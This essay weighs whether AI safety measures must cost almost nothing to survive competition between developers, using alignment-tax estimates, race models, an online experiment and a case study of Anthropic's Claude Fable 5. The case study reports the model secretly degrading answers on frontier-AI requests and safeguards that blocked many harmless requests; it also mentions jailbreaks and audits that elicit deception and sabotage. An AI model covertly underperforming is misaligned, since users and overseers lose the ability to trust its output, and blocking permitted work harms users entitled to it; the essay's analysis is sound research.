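# Whether safety measures must cost almost nothing to survive competition between AI developers

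## What the argument says and what it assumes

An AI developer can make its models safer by, for example, training them to refuse dangerous requests, screening their answers with a second system, testing them for months before release, or deciding not to sell a model at all. Nearly all such measures cost money, take time or drive away customers. Several companies sell similar models, so a developer that accepts these drawbacks has to worry about rivals that do not.

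Many people who work on AI safety conclude from this that under competition only measures with a cost near zero stay in use, because a developer with higher costs loses to its competitors. Researchers who believe this "low-cost claim" look for techniques that cost little and set expensive ones aside, including some that might work better.

### The safety tax and its parts

The cost of safety measures is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people want of it. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the phrase first appears in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The word "tax" is a little misleading, because much of it is not money. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of this debate takes place, lists extra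 developer time, extra computing and lost performance. A developer also loses something when a release is delayed or customers leave. The safety tax is everything a developer loses by including a measure rather than leaving it out. The performance cost is the part that users notice, in the form of weaker answers, slower answers or refused requests.

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the winter of 2022–23. A performance tax is any ability a model loses through alignment. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release.

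InstructGPT is a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that the company trained on human ratings to follow instructions. Leike guessed that developing it cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost. He estimated that the process took about nine months the first time and about three once the team could reuse its code and data. Most of the development cost does not grow with the size of the model, so it is less of a burden for a large developer than one might expect.

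Lost performance is harder to express in money. Leike suggested measuring it by how much extra computing the aligned model needs, each time somebody uses it, to match the quality of the unaligned one. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match a single answer from the unaligned model, the tax is 100%. A company can then treat the lost quality as a running cost and compare it with its revenue.

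The same tax can be ruinous or trivial, depending on the market. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) called a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its competitors, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if it can be ready as soon as they are, or not much later. Which of these decides the outcome depends on the contest. If AI improves explosively once it passes some threshold, and whoever gets there first gains a decisive advantage, then a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but 100 days late, loses. If AI agents instead take over the world economy gradually, over decades, a delay of 100 days hardly matters, and the designs that spread are those with the best combination of quality and price.

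How well a safety measure competes can depend on the contest. Kokotajlo's example is impact regularisation, which alters an AI to avoid having large effects on the world. Such an AI could do well in an ordinary economy but would make a poor adviser to a government in a struggle with other governments, because that advice is useful only if it has large effects. The tax therefore has to be "near zero" in whatever the competitors are competing on.

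### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano's *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies, governments and others can be willing to pay it and hold a system back until it is aligned, or researchers can reduce it until developers are willing to bear what remains. Researchers can reduce it by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Christiano's talk dealt mostly with reducing the tax. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented under Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) that a good part of policy work belongs to the first approach, because better coordination makes people more able to pay. In these terms, the low-cost claim is that developers will not stay willing to pay the tax under competition, so the only option is to reduce it.

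In an undated essay on the website Arbital, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano wrote that there was a good chance society could handle a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, but that it was pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold gap. He estimated that with a tenfold gap in productivity, money invested in unsafe systems would multiply its relative influence by 30 to 1,000 within a decade. Even a little defection, meaning that some developers drop or never adopt a safety measure that reduces efficiency in order to gain on those who keep it, would then swamp everyone else. Informal pressures can make up for a small gap. For instance, researchers would generally rather work on projects that they think benefit people, which makes it slightly harder for unsafe projects to compete.

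Leike put the limit lower. In a competitive market, he wrote, "even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive", because customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers, and many will leave one that costs 10% more. The two estimates do not flatly contradict each other, because Leike had in mind a company in a market where nobody enforces common standards, while Christiano was thinking of a whole society that could push back against unsafe projects. Much of the disagreement over the low-cost claim is about how much pushback to expect.

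Both men treated the tax as a single number, but Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, let it vary with how powerful the technology has become. Some safety problems need solving only once, as when builders switch to fire-resistant materials, while others, such as computer security, need new work for as long as the underlying systems keep changing. Cotton-Barratt expected most technologies to involve both kinds of problem, so that the necessary tax climbs to a peak while people are still working out how to be safe and later settles at a long-run level. Coordination should be fairly easy if the peak never passes 0.1% of what developers spend on capabilities, but developers will need very serious coordination if it reaches a thousand times capabilities spending. A developer that can afford its safety measures today may therefore be unable to afford those it needs a few generations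 of models later.

### Five premises

Stated loosely, the low-cost claim is hard to test. Stated in full, it rests on five premises about a given measure:

1. The measure costs its developer something.
2. Rivals can leave it out.
3. Customers choose on performance and price.
4. No insurer, regulator or other outsider makes up the loss.
5. A developer that falls behind stops mattering: it closes, copies its rivals, or becomes too small to affect what the others do.

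If all five hold, the conclusion follows. The developer with the measure loses customers or profit, nothing makes up for the loss, its rivals grow, and the measure soon disappears from the market. Leike's example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer safeguards and reached more users. As Leike noted, this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

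Critics have most directly challenged the premise that safety costs something. The main example in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers promoted the method, and it makes models less toxic, but every major developer adopted it because it also makes models far more useful. Leike's figures for InstructGPT support this. Human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when testers gave the larger model worked examples to imitate.

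Readers of the 2024 essay objected that it lumps together training a model to be helpful, which improves the product, and training it to refuse harmful requests, which probably does not, and that a developer could do one without the other. Leike had expressed a similar reservation about the InstructGPT result, which left out the effect of content restrictions. The objection seems right, so one has to ask of each measure separately whether it makes the product better or worse. Some safeguards plainly make it worse, such as those on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which blocked harmless requests. A measure that benefits the developer overall is no counterexample to the low-cost claim, because anyone who holds the claim would expect developers to adopt such a measure.

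Will Rinehart went further in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute. He argued that competition itself produces better-aligned models, because the pressure to release new models has given companies a powerful incentive to build better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor. An AI agent puts the model under test through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour, and a separate model scores the results. During 2025 the misalignment scores fell sharply while the models became more capable, with improvements at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Rinehart quoted Leike, by then head of alignment at Anthropic, who valued the audits because they gave the company a number to improve step by step.

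Rinehart argued that much alignment work carries no net cost and that companies that do it well come out ahead. This is partly plausible, because customers have good reason to avoid a model that deceives them or sabotages their work. But the scores show only that alignment improved while companies competed, not that competition improved it, and Rinehart did not estimate what the improvement cost. He also called xAI "a different story altogether", so at least one company could lag on alignment and still compete. Customers also have much less reason to care about harms to other people, such as help with building a weapon. Rinehart acknowledged that the trend might not hold as models grow more powerful.

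The argument assumes that rivals can leave a safety measure out, which is not true where an enforced rule binds all of them. Leike's warning about costly alignment applied only to markets without enforced universal standards. A law can bind every developer within a country, though not those abroad. Voluntary pledges bind less, because a company can weaken its own pledge when others do not follow. Safeguards are especially hard to enforce on open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the model and alter it to remove a safeguard.

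The premise that customers choose on performance and price is weaker if some buyers will pay more for safety or refuse to buy without it. These buyers can act on that preference only if the safety property is checkable, meaning that an outsider can confirm it without trusting the maker. If they can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, they will choose on performance and price, however much they care about safety.

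Some AI systems have no customers, such as Leike's example of an AI that a company uses for its own alignment research. If this research would cost 1% of the next model's development cost without safety measures for the AI doing it, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a company might well accept. Leike thought that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be tolerable for such a system, although delay would still matter because alignment research has to keep up with the models.

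Insurers and regulators can make the premise that no outsider makes up the loss false. An insurer may charge less to insure a product that has the measure, and a regulator may fine developers who lack it or allow only developers who have it to sell. Restricting sales in this way also stops rivals from leaving the measure out, so it makes two premises false. The outside reward for a safety measure is what buyers, insurers and regulators give a developer for having it.

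The remaining premise, about developers who fall behind, could fail if competition works slowly or doesn't threaten the developer in question. Christiano described a safety-conscious project so far ahead of its rivals that it can use inefficient but safe AI. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sketched a more modest version in which a leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months to make its systems safe. A company can use up such a lead only once, so it suits safety measures that cause a one-time delay better than those that slow the company permanently.

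Another version of the low-cost claim does not involve customers. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined an AI company in a hurry, with ten employees who take the danger of misaligned AI seriously and a management that mostly does not. The ten might have 3% of the company's computing. Their measures have to use few resources and be very easy for colleagues to comply with, because the company will roll back anything that makes someone else's work harder. Some readers thought this scenario too hopeful. One suggested that 0.3% of the computing was likelier, and said that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected. If that reader is right, very few measures have a tax near zero, and a world in which the low-cost claim holds is more dangerous than people looking for such measures suppose.

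### When a developer adopts a costly measure

Each premise is either true or false, whereas real markets offer developers some reward for safety, often a small one. A condition with amounts in it handles this better. A developer that cares about profit adopts a measure when

L ≤ B + I + R + A

Here L is the profit the developer loses by adopting the measure, B is the extra profit from buyers who want it, and I is the saving on insurance. R is the expected regulatory loss the measure avoids (the chance of a penalty or ban multiplied by what it would cost). A is the reduction in the developer's own expected losses from accidents. The low-cost claim is the case where the right-hand side is close to zero, so L must be too.

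The last term is smaller than one might think, because A includes only the part of the harm that the developer would have to pay for. If an accident would do a billion dollars of damage and the developer would end up paying ten million, A is ten million dollars. Eyal and Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, describe the rewards from powerful models as private and the harms as socialised. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, argues that protection against human extinction, the most extreme harm, is a common good, so no single developer has enough incentive to provide it.

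An invented example shows how the condition works, with all amounts in millions of dollars a year. A developer has revenue of 1,000 and spends 400 on serving its customers, which leaves a profit of 600. A safety measure would raise the cost of serving each customer by 5% and drive away 3% of customers. Revenue would fall to 970, and serving costs would be 400 × 1.05 × 0.97 = 407.4. Profit would therefore fall by 37.4 to 562.6. Of that drop, 18 is lost profit on the customers who leave and 19.4 is the extra cost of serving those who stay.

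Now suppose that some buyers accept only products that have passed an independent safety audit, and that the measure lets the developer pass. Contracts with these buyers bring in 50 of revenue and cost 21 to serve, so they add 29 of profit. The developer's insurer charges it 4 less. The measure also removes a 2% chance of losing 300 to a regulator's penalty or an accident, which is worth 6.

| | With the audited contracts | Without them |
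|---|---|---|
| Profit lost (L) | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| Extra profit from buyers (B) | 29 | 0 |
| Insurance saved (I) | 4 | 4 |
| Regulatory and accident losses avoided (R + A) | 6 | 6 |
| Total gained | 39 | 10 |
| Decision | Adopt | Drop |

The measure costs the same in both columns, and only the buyers differ. With the contracts, the developer comes out ahead by only 1.6, so it would drop the measure if 3.3% of customers left instead of 3%. It would also drop the measure if serving costs rose by 10%, the size of tax that worried Leike, because the loss would then be 56.8 against a gain of 38.

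The right-hand column shows roughly what "near zero" means. With only 10 to gain, the developer could accept a measure that raised serving costs by 2.5% and drove nobody away, or one that added no costs and drove away about 1.7% of customers. It would reject anything much more burdensome. If every rival adopted the same measure, customers would have no reason to leave, but serving costs would still rise by 20, twice the gain, so the developers would have to raise their prices to cover the difference. Leike likewise expected companies to resist expensive alignment techniques even without competition.

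The condition leaves out developers that accept a lower profit because their leaders or staff think the danger is real. Their conviction adds a term to the right-hand side. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, written for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, Shlegeris argued that a developer that shares safety researchers' concerns will choose whatever reduces risk most for a given sacrifice, so it makes sense to ask how large its safety budget is. A developer under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will choose whatever satisfies them. Cost is then only one consideration, and how easily outsiders can understand a measure and verify that it is in place may matter more.

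This directly affects the terms B, I and R. An insurer cannot give a discount for a safeguard it cannot confirm, and the buyers in the example paid for products that had passed an audit. So an expensive measure that outsiders can check may survive even when a cheaper and more effective one earns its developer nothing because it is hidden inside the training process.

The example also treats rivals' behavior as fixed. It takes the loss of 3% of customers as given, but in practice that figure depends on what other developers do about safety, which depends in turn on what they expect this developer to do. Formal race models deal with that interaction.

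## Race models and a laboratory experiment on cutting safety

Race models simplify the interaction between developers enough to solve it mathematically. The solution is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own.

### Safety as a handicap

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, which it can't choose, and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety. If the winner chose 0.7, its project succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends in disaster.

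A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, teams differ a lot in capability, so cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning, rather than letting an equally careful rival win, is worth e times the safety level. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the two balance:

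safety × e / μ = 1 / n, so safety = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling either the number of teams or their hostility halves the safety they choose.

Teams that know only their own capability choose safety in proportion to it, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins. Its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e (again up to 1), so a closer race is more dangerous. At that level of safety, the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to overtake.

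With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more hostility and more knowledge generally raise the risk, but there are exceptions. When μ and hostility are both low, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. When teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams lowers the risk slightly, because a weak, reckless team is unlikely to beat many others. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

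The model assumes that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, and that no buyers, insurers or regulators reward it. Teams still often choose a good deal of safety, because they would lose everything in a disaster. Their safety falls to nothing only as μ approaches zero, when the slightest precaution can decide the race. The model therefore supports a weaker claim than the low-cost claim, which is that how much safety survives depends on how much of an advantage a team gets by cutting it.

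### Firms that can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a constant rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is some chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

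If the danger is low enough, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace, because either one gains by racing. If it is high enough, keeping level with the threshold is an equilibrium and racing at full speed regardless is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are possible. Both firms would prefer the slower one, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the rival races regardless, the leader earns 0.345 per unit of its initial profit by racing from the start and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up. The leader will give up its lead if it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, provided that safety isn't too far behind.

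Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. If progress is visible, the rival can respond at once. Knowledge of a rival's progress therefore helps sustain restraint here, whereas it usually has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model. This supports outside monitoring of what companies have built but not released.

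The result depends on the assumption that a disaster ends the firms' own profits, so it is weaker for a company that would pay for only a small part of the damage.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects the way they divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI here means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the paper, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not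 it took part, so it may as well try to win.

This model depends on a very large reward for being first and a catastrophe that harms everyone. It still offers some encouragement for a cautious firm, because if one firm can credibly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

More competitors increase the danger in some race models but not in others. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more reduces recklessness. Polborn also helped to produce a model with the opposite result, so it would be unwise to base a policy on the number of AI companies alone.

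### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantified the losses from going slowly. The model covers a "takeoff", the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Gan fixed the safety share at 5%. Each lab chooses a constant share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers.

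Safety research builds knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A lab that moves slowly has more of this knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at each level, when something could go wrong. In Gan's main calibration, the effect of the extra knowledge is larger, so delay reduces risk.

Competing labs go faster than they would if they agreed on a pace, for two reasons. First, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake, but each of three equal labs counts only its own third of the loss. Second, the labs are competing for a commercial prize, which an earlier lab is more likely to win. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

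Gan then calculated how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard over the whole takeoff before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, the required reduction is 0.0025. A racing lab requires 0.083, about 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 comes from preferring earlier profits, 0.005 from ignoring the other labs' losses, and 0.075 from the contest.

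The three racing labs put 50% of their computing into capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put 0.06% into that research, the takeoff lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe is about 6%.

How much of this 69-point gap is due to the contest depends on the order in which one removes the two forces. If the prize goes to a random lab, the probability falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If the labs instead begin by counting all the danger their own research adds, it falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the last 39% of the gap. The order matters because the forces multiply each other: a lab that counts a third of the danger is three times as responsive to any reward for speed. Gan repeated the calculation for a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed:

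| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The contest is therefore the larger cause on average only in the more dangerous case.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose numbers are judgments. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, a prize worth half of what the industry has at stake, and a discount rate of 3% a year, then fitted the value of a head start so that racing labs would choose the 50% share. The contest therefore accounts for whatever impatience and neglected losses could not explain, which makes its large part in the main calibration less surprising.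 The 69 months are a result of the model, but they depend on all these inputs.

The calibration fails for some plausible inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of a head start makes labs choose the 50% share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those estimates don't assume such a fast takeoff. If a head start counts for half as much as in the main calibration, racing labs use 8% of their computing for research and take about 29 months. I therefore trust the direction of Gan's results much more than the number of months.

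One lab's restraint achieves little in this model. When one of the three adopts the 0.06% share, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from a common rule. Much of this fall comes directly from the cautious lab, which was the source of only a third of the hazard. If the others had not slowed at all, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%. The others have slightly less to gain from speed once one competitor has dropped back, but they are still competing with each other.

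More safety research does not solve the problem by itself either. If every lab must devote 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, it would be 4%. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could then get ahead.

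The safety tax in this model is lost speed rather than worse answers. A lab that cuts capability research has more computing power left to serve its customers, and no customer gets a refusal. Gan also leaves revenue from customers during the takeoff out of the labs' payoffs. The results therefore bear on how quickly companies should train new models, but they help little in judging a safeguard that blocks requests, where the loss comes from customers who can leave the same day.

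### How much safety a lead can pay for

A developer that is ahead can afford to lose some speed. If it runs a fraction s slower than its rivals for T months, it loses sT months of progress relative to them. With a lead of L months (L here is time, not the lost profit of the earlier condition), it stays level or ahead as long as

sT ≤ L

A three-month lead therefore covers a 25% slowdown for a year, since 0.25 × 12 = 3. It would also cover a 10% slowdown for two and a half years, or a halt for three months. Greenblatt considered leads of two to nine months, which would cover a 25% slowdown for between eight months and three years.

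These taxes are large by the standards of the low-cost claim, but they are temporary. If the measure has to stay in place for ten years, a 3-month lead covers a slowdown of only 2.5%. As the race gets longer, the tax that a lead can cover shrinks toward zero, unless the developer can renew its lead.

This calculation assumes that rivals keep a constant speed and learn nothing from the leader. If they copied the leader, the lead would run out sooner. But a cut in research computing can cause less delay than one might expect. In Gan's calibration, halving the research share of computing from 50% to 25% moves the end of the takeoff from 18 months to about 22, because research has diminishing returns and the supply of computing keeps growing. A lead of roughly four months would cover that delay.

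A lab that uses its lead for safety work can lose some of its chance of winning even if no rival overtakes it. By Gan's formula, a lab three months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 38.5% chance of winning the prize. If it uses the whole lead for safety, its chance drops to 33.3%. A company that cares only about profit would want something in return for those roughly five percentage points.

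### An experiment with paired players

All these models assume that competitors calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports what people actually did. The experiment paired participants from Prolific, a website for online studies, as rival companies in a technological race. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed it. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward.

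In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A player advanced 1 step by choosing safe and 1.5 by choosing unsafe. Two safe players earned 1 unit each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one chose safe, that player earned 0.6 and the other earned 2.4. Choosing safe therefore slowed a player by a third and reduced their earnings by 1.4 units a round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

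Unsafe moves carried a private risk. The winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but a loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had always chosen unsafe moves, and half that for a player who had chosen them half the time.

In a nine-round game, two players who always choose safe finish with 59 units each. Two who always choose unsafe can expect 61 units at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Mutual safety is much better in the two riskier groups, but each player still has a reason to choose unsafe. If one player makes a single unsafe move and the other makes none, the first wins the whole prize instead of half, and its expected earnings rise from 59 to about 99 even at a maximum risk of 90%.

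Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected participants to make fewer unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a participant's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe moves. The results supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe move 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

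The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results did not match their model. Participants in that group chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time. This was significantly more than in either of the other groups in direct comparisons, but the difference was not significant in the regressions. People may respond to private risk when it goes from small to large, but this evidence is weak.

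The more interesting findings came from exploratory analysis, which the researchers designed after the planned tests had failed. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Among participants who had just played safe and were in an average race position, the odds of an unsafe move were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. This was the most robust result in the main regressions, although it fell just short of significance in the preregistered form (p = 0.057).

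The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, those further behind were more likely to choose unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reversed, and those who were ahead tended to choose unsafe again. A simpler regression that averaged over these situations also linked being ahead with slightly more unsafe play. Race position seems to have mattered in some situations, but the results don't clearly show that falling behind drove unsafe development.

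Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which players use one of four strategies, two of which copy the opponent's previous move. It reproduced the broad differences between the groups, but it fit best when much of the players' behavior was random. Copying is therefore a possible explanation, but the simulation doesn't rule out others.

The experiment is at most suggestive about how companies behave. Participants played for a few pounds over about nine rounds, while a company's decisions involve managers, engineers and lawyers and may affect it for years. Every participant had a rival and the same incentive to win, so the experiment cannot show how much unsafe play competition caused. It also left out harm to other people and the customers and regulators who might reward caution.

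The experiment also doesn't settle whether costly safety measures survive competition. Participants chose the safe option about 42% of the time even though it cut their speed by a third, but no one went out of business, and a few more rounds of losing did them little harm. The finding most likely to carry over to companies is that participants responded to their opponent's last move, because people who run companies also watch their rivals. If it does, it could help safety as well as harm it, since participants were also more likely to switch to safe play after their opponent had played safe.

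## Claude Fable 5: a model sold with safeguards that blocked harmless requests

Unlike the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, who had a rival but no customers, the AI company Anthropic had both when it began selling Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic knew that the model's safeguards would stop many people from doing harmless work. It kept them in place for months, although the US government forced the model off the market for part of that time.

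### A wide safety margin

In April 2026 Anthropic offered an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that defend important software. The model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic said it would sell such abilities to everyone only once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse. On June 9 it released the next version in two forms. The selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anyone could buy Fable 5, the same model with the safeguards in place, at the same price.

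The main safeguards are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. In Fable 5 they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier blocks something in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic estimated that these "fallbacks" occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the system by default refused blocked requests from businesses that build their own software on the model, unless they had arranged a fallback themselves.

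The 5% is an average across very different users. Most biology and chemistry requests set off the classifiers, so a biologist who paid for Fable 5 mostly got answers from Opus 4.8, while someone drafting contracts would rarely have noticed the classifiers. The 5% also includes requests that the classifiers were right to block, so the share of sessions with a false positive (a harmless request that was blocked) must have been lower.

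A classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Harmless and harmful requests overlap, since a company checking its own software for flaws and a criminal looking for a way in may ask for much the same thing. Anthropic therefore sets the cut-off low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than at any earlier launch. A wide margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only a little, and if the margin is wide, what they unlock is probably harmless.

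As the margin widens, the classifier blocks more and more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops, because harmful requests are rare and it catches the obvious ones first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million requests about cybersecurity include 1,000 harmful ones. A narrow margin stops 950 of them and blocks 5,000 harmless requests, while a wider one stops 990 and blocks 50,000. Widening the margin therefore stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 1,125 for each. That may be worthwhile for society if one of the 40 would have helped somebody attack a hospital, but the customers whose harmless requests are blocked get nothing in return.

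The safety tax on Fable 5 went beyond blocked requests. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also began keeping all business customers' traffic with the model for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that keeping this data "carries real costs for us with customers".

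Anthropic accepted so many false positives partly to avoid delaying the release. Making the safeguards more precise first would have postponed general access by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In Leike's terms, the company accepted a performance tax instead of a time-to-deployment tax, and expected to reduce the performance tax once the model was on sale.

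### The hidden safeguard

Another classifier screened for work on frontier AI, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic did not want to speed up other developers whose models might carry the same risks without the same protection. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that, at first, the model would still answer these requests but would deliberately make its answers worse without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

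Within hours of the release, AI researchers protested on social media. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice appalling, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". The next day Anthropic apologised, said it had made the wrong tradeoff, and promised to make the safeguard visible. Fable 5 now redirects these requests to an Opus model, as it does with the other restricted topics.

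The share of requests that a safeguard affects is therefore a poor measure of how much it hurts the developer. This one affected very little traffic, yet it provoked a bigger backlash than the visible blocks on biology and cybersecurity. If a model may secretly give bad answers, anyone who gets a weak answer has reason to wonder whether the safeguard caused it, including the great majority whose requests never triggered it. Making the safeguard visible did not answer every objection. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while stopping others from doing so.

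### Withdrawal and return

On June 12, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company of an extra export-licence requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

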